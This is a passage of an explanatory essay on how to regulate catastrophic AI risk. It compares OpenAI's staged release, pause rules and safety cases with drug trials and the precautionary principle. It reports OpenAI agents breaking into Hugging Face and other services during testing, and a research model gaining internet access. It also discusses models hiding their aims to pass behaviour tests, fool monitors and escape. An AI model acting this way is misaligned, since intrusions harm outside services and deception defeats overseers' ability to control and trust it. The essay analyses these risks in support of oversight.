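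The science writer Philip Ball distrusts the whole discussion. His *We're all going to die, but not from AI* treats extinction as a story the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. Companies may well benefit from making their products sound powerful, but Häggström, an academic critic of those companies, has no such motive. A suspicious motive also wouldn't make the claim about extinction false.

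Doubt about the estimates also lowers the estimated risk less than it might seem. If someone thinks there is only a 1% chance that Hubinger's 10% is correct, and otherwise no danger, they should still put the risk at 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.1% over the decade. That is 1 in 10,000 a year, which equals the British ceiling. To get down to one in a million a year, they would have to be 99.99% sure that he is wrong. The same reasoning would give some weight to any crank who predicts the end of the world, but it is easier to be 99.99% sure that a crank is wrong than that someone who studies these systems for a living is wrong.

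### The precautionary principle

When nobody can measure a risk, regulators often turn to the precautionary principle. Governments adopted one version in the Rio Declaration at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this version, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective precautions. Applied to AI, this is sensible but modest, because it doesn't establish how much precaution is enough. A stronger version would forbid a technology until its developer had shown that it was safe.

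The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Without advanced AI, people might die of diseases it could have cured or in a pandemic it could have stopped, and nobody can prove they won't. Anyone who demands proof of safety from AI developers should therefore also demand it from supporters of a ban.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower principle in 2006. He argued that people should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, but only if they have no reliable probabilities and taking the risk would gain them little they care about and could lead to an unacceptable outcome. AI clearly meets the last condition and probably the first. People disagree about the second, because a healthy person who is content with a normal lifespan has much less to gain from superintelligence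 than a dying patient does.

A better answer to Sunstein is that people can end a delay when they learn more, but they can't undo extinction. Deaths during the delay are also irreversible, so this answer is strongest for people who care about humanity's survival as well as their own.

### What drug companies must do and what AI companies do

Drug companies also face unknown risks. They give a new drug to a few people first, set rules in advance for when to stop, and must convince a regulator that the drug is safe enough before they go further. OpenAI adopted parts of this approach in 2026.

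OpenAI's rules now differ by stage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers research, use by staff and release to the public, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. During training, the most advanced models have no live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which an early stage proved useful. The company gave a few staff a model built for long tasks, and it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

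OpenAI also has something like stopping rules. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company then paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Under the new rules, if an alert suggests that a model has crossed an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is a sound rule because it puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research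 model gained limited internet access.

The burden of proof before training is less clear. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are thorough, evidence-based arguments about a system's risk. OpenAI treated full safety cases as a goal because each new level of capability makes models harder to predict than aircraft or reactors. It had introduced safety cases by November, but Khlaaf and West's objection to other companies applies here too. A safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a limit society has already set, and without that limit the company decides for itself what counts as safe enough.

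The law doesn't set a numerical limit on acceptable AI risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses catastrophic risks under Californian and European rules. California's law covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, but it sets no maximum probability for them. HSE's guideline also starts at 50 deaths, but it sets a maximum frequency of once in 5,000 years.

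A dangerous result doesn't necessarily prevent a release either. In September OpenAI gave its Astra model the company's highest rating for hacking ability, "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that with the right tools the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI responded to the rating with stronger safeguards and released the model.

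Outside checks remain largely voluntary. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four independent groups would evaluate models and safeguards from inside the company, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. These groups resemble the committees that monitor drug trials, but the FDA can also halt a trial against the company's wishes. By contrast, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, according to a Financial Times report cited by Manx Radio.

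Competition weakens the rules further. dig.watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar ones. A drug company, by contrast, can't skip a trial because a competitor did. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a remedy OpenAI has since proposed, under which all developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold should be or how a company would pass the check.

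### Where a staged release can teach

Releasing a model in stages works well for harms that leave most people unhurt. A few thousand users can reveal that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, and its maker can correct the problem before millions more rely on it. The attack on Hugging Face was serious, but OpenAI learned from it to isolate its training systems better.

A run of safe releases provides much less evidence about the risk of extinction. To be 95% confident that each release had less than a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, people would need to see about 30,000 similar releases without a catastrophe. No company will ever release that many models, and the models wouldn't be similar.

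Nuclear engineers avoid this problem by estimating how often each safeguard fails. OpenAI relies on training models to behave as intended, monitoring them, and using security measures to limit what they can reach. As with backup systems in a reactor, multiplying the failure rates understates the chance that every safeguard fails if one cause can defeat them all. A model clever enough to hide its aims might pass the behaviour tests and fool the monitors. OpenAI also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, so a flaw the models share could weaken several safeguards at once.

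Häggström considers testing such models circular, because the results are trustworthy only if the model isn't deceiving the testers, which is one of the things the tests are meant to find out. Monitors that inspect a model's internal activity, as OpenAI's now do, partly avoid this problem, provided that researchers can recognise deception in that activity.

Small stages also protect people only if the harm stays within the stage. When a drug poisons a volunteer, nobody outside the trial falls ill. A model that could escape and overpower everyone would be as dangerous with ten test users as with a billion. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so such a model might escape before it had any users. A check before release would then come too late, and the company would need its evidence before training made the model capable of escaping.
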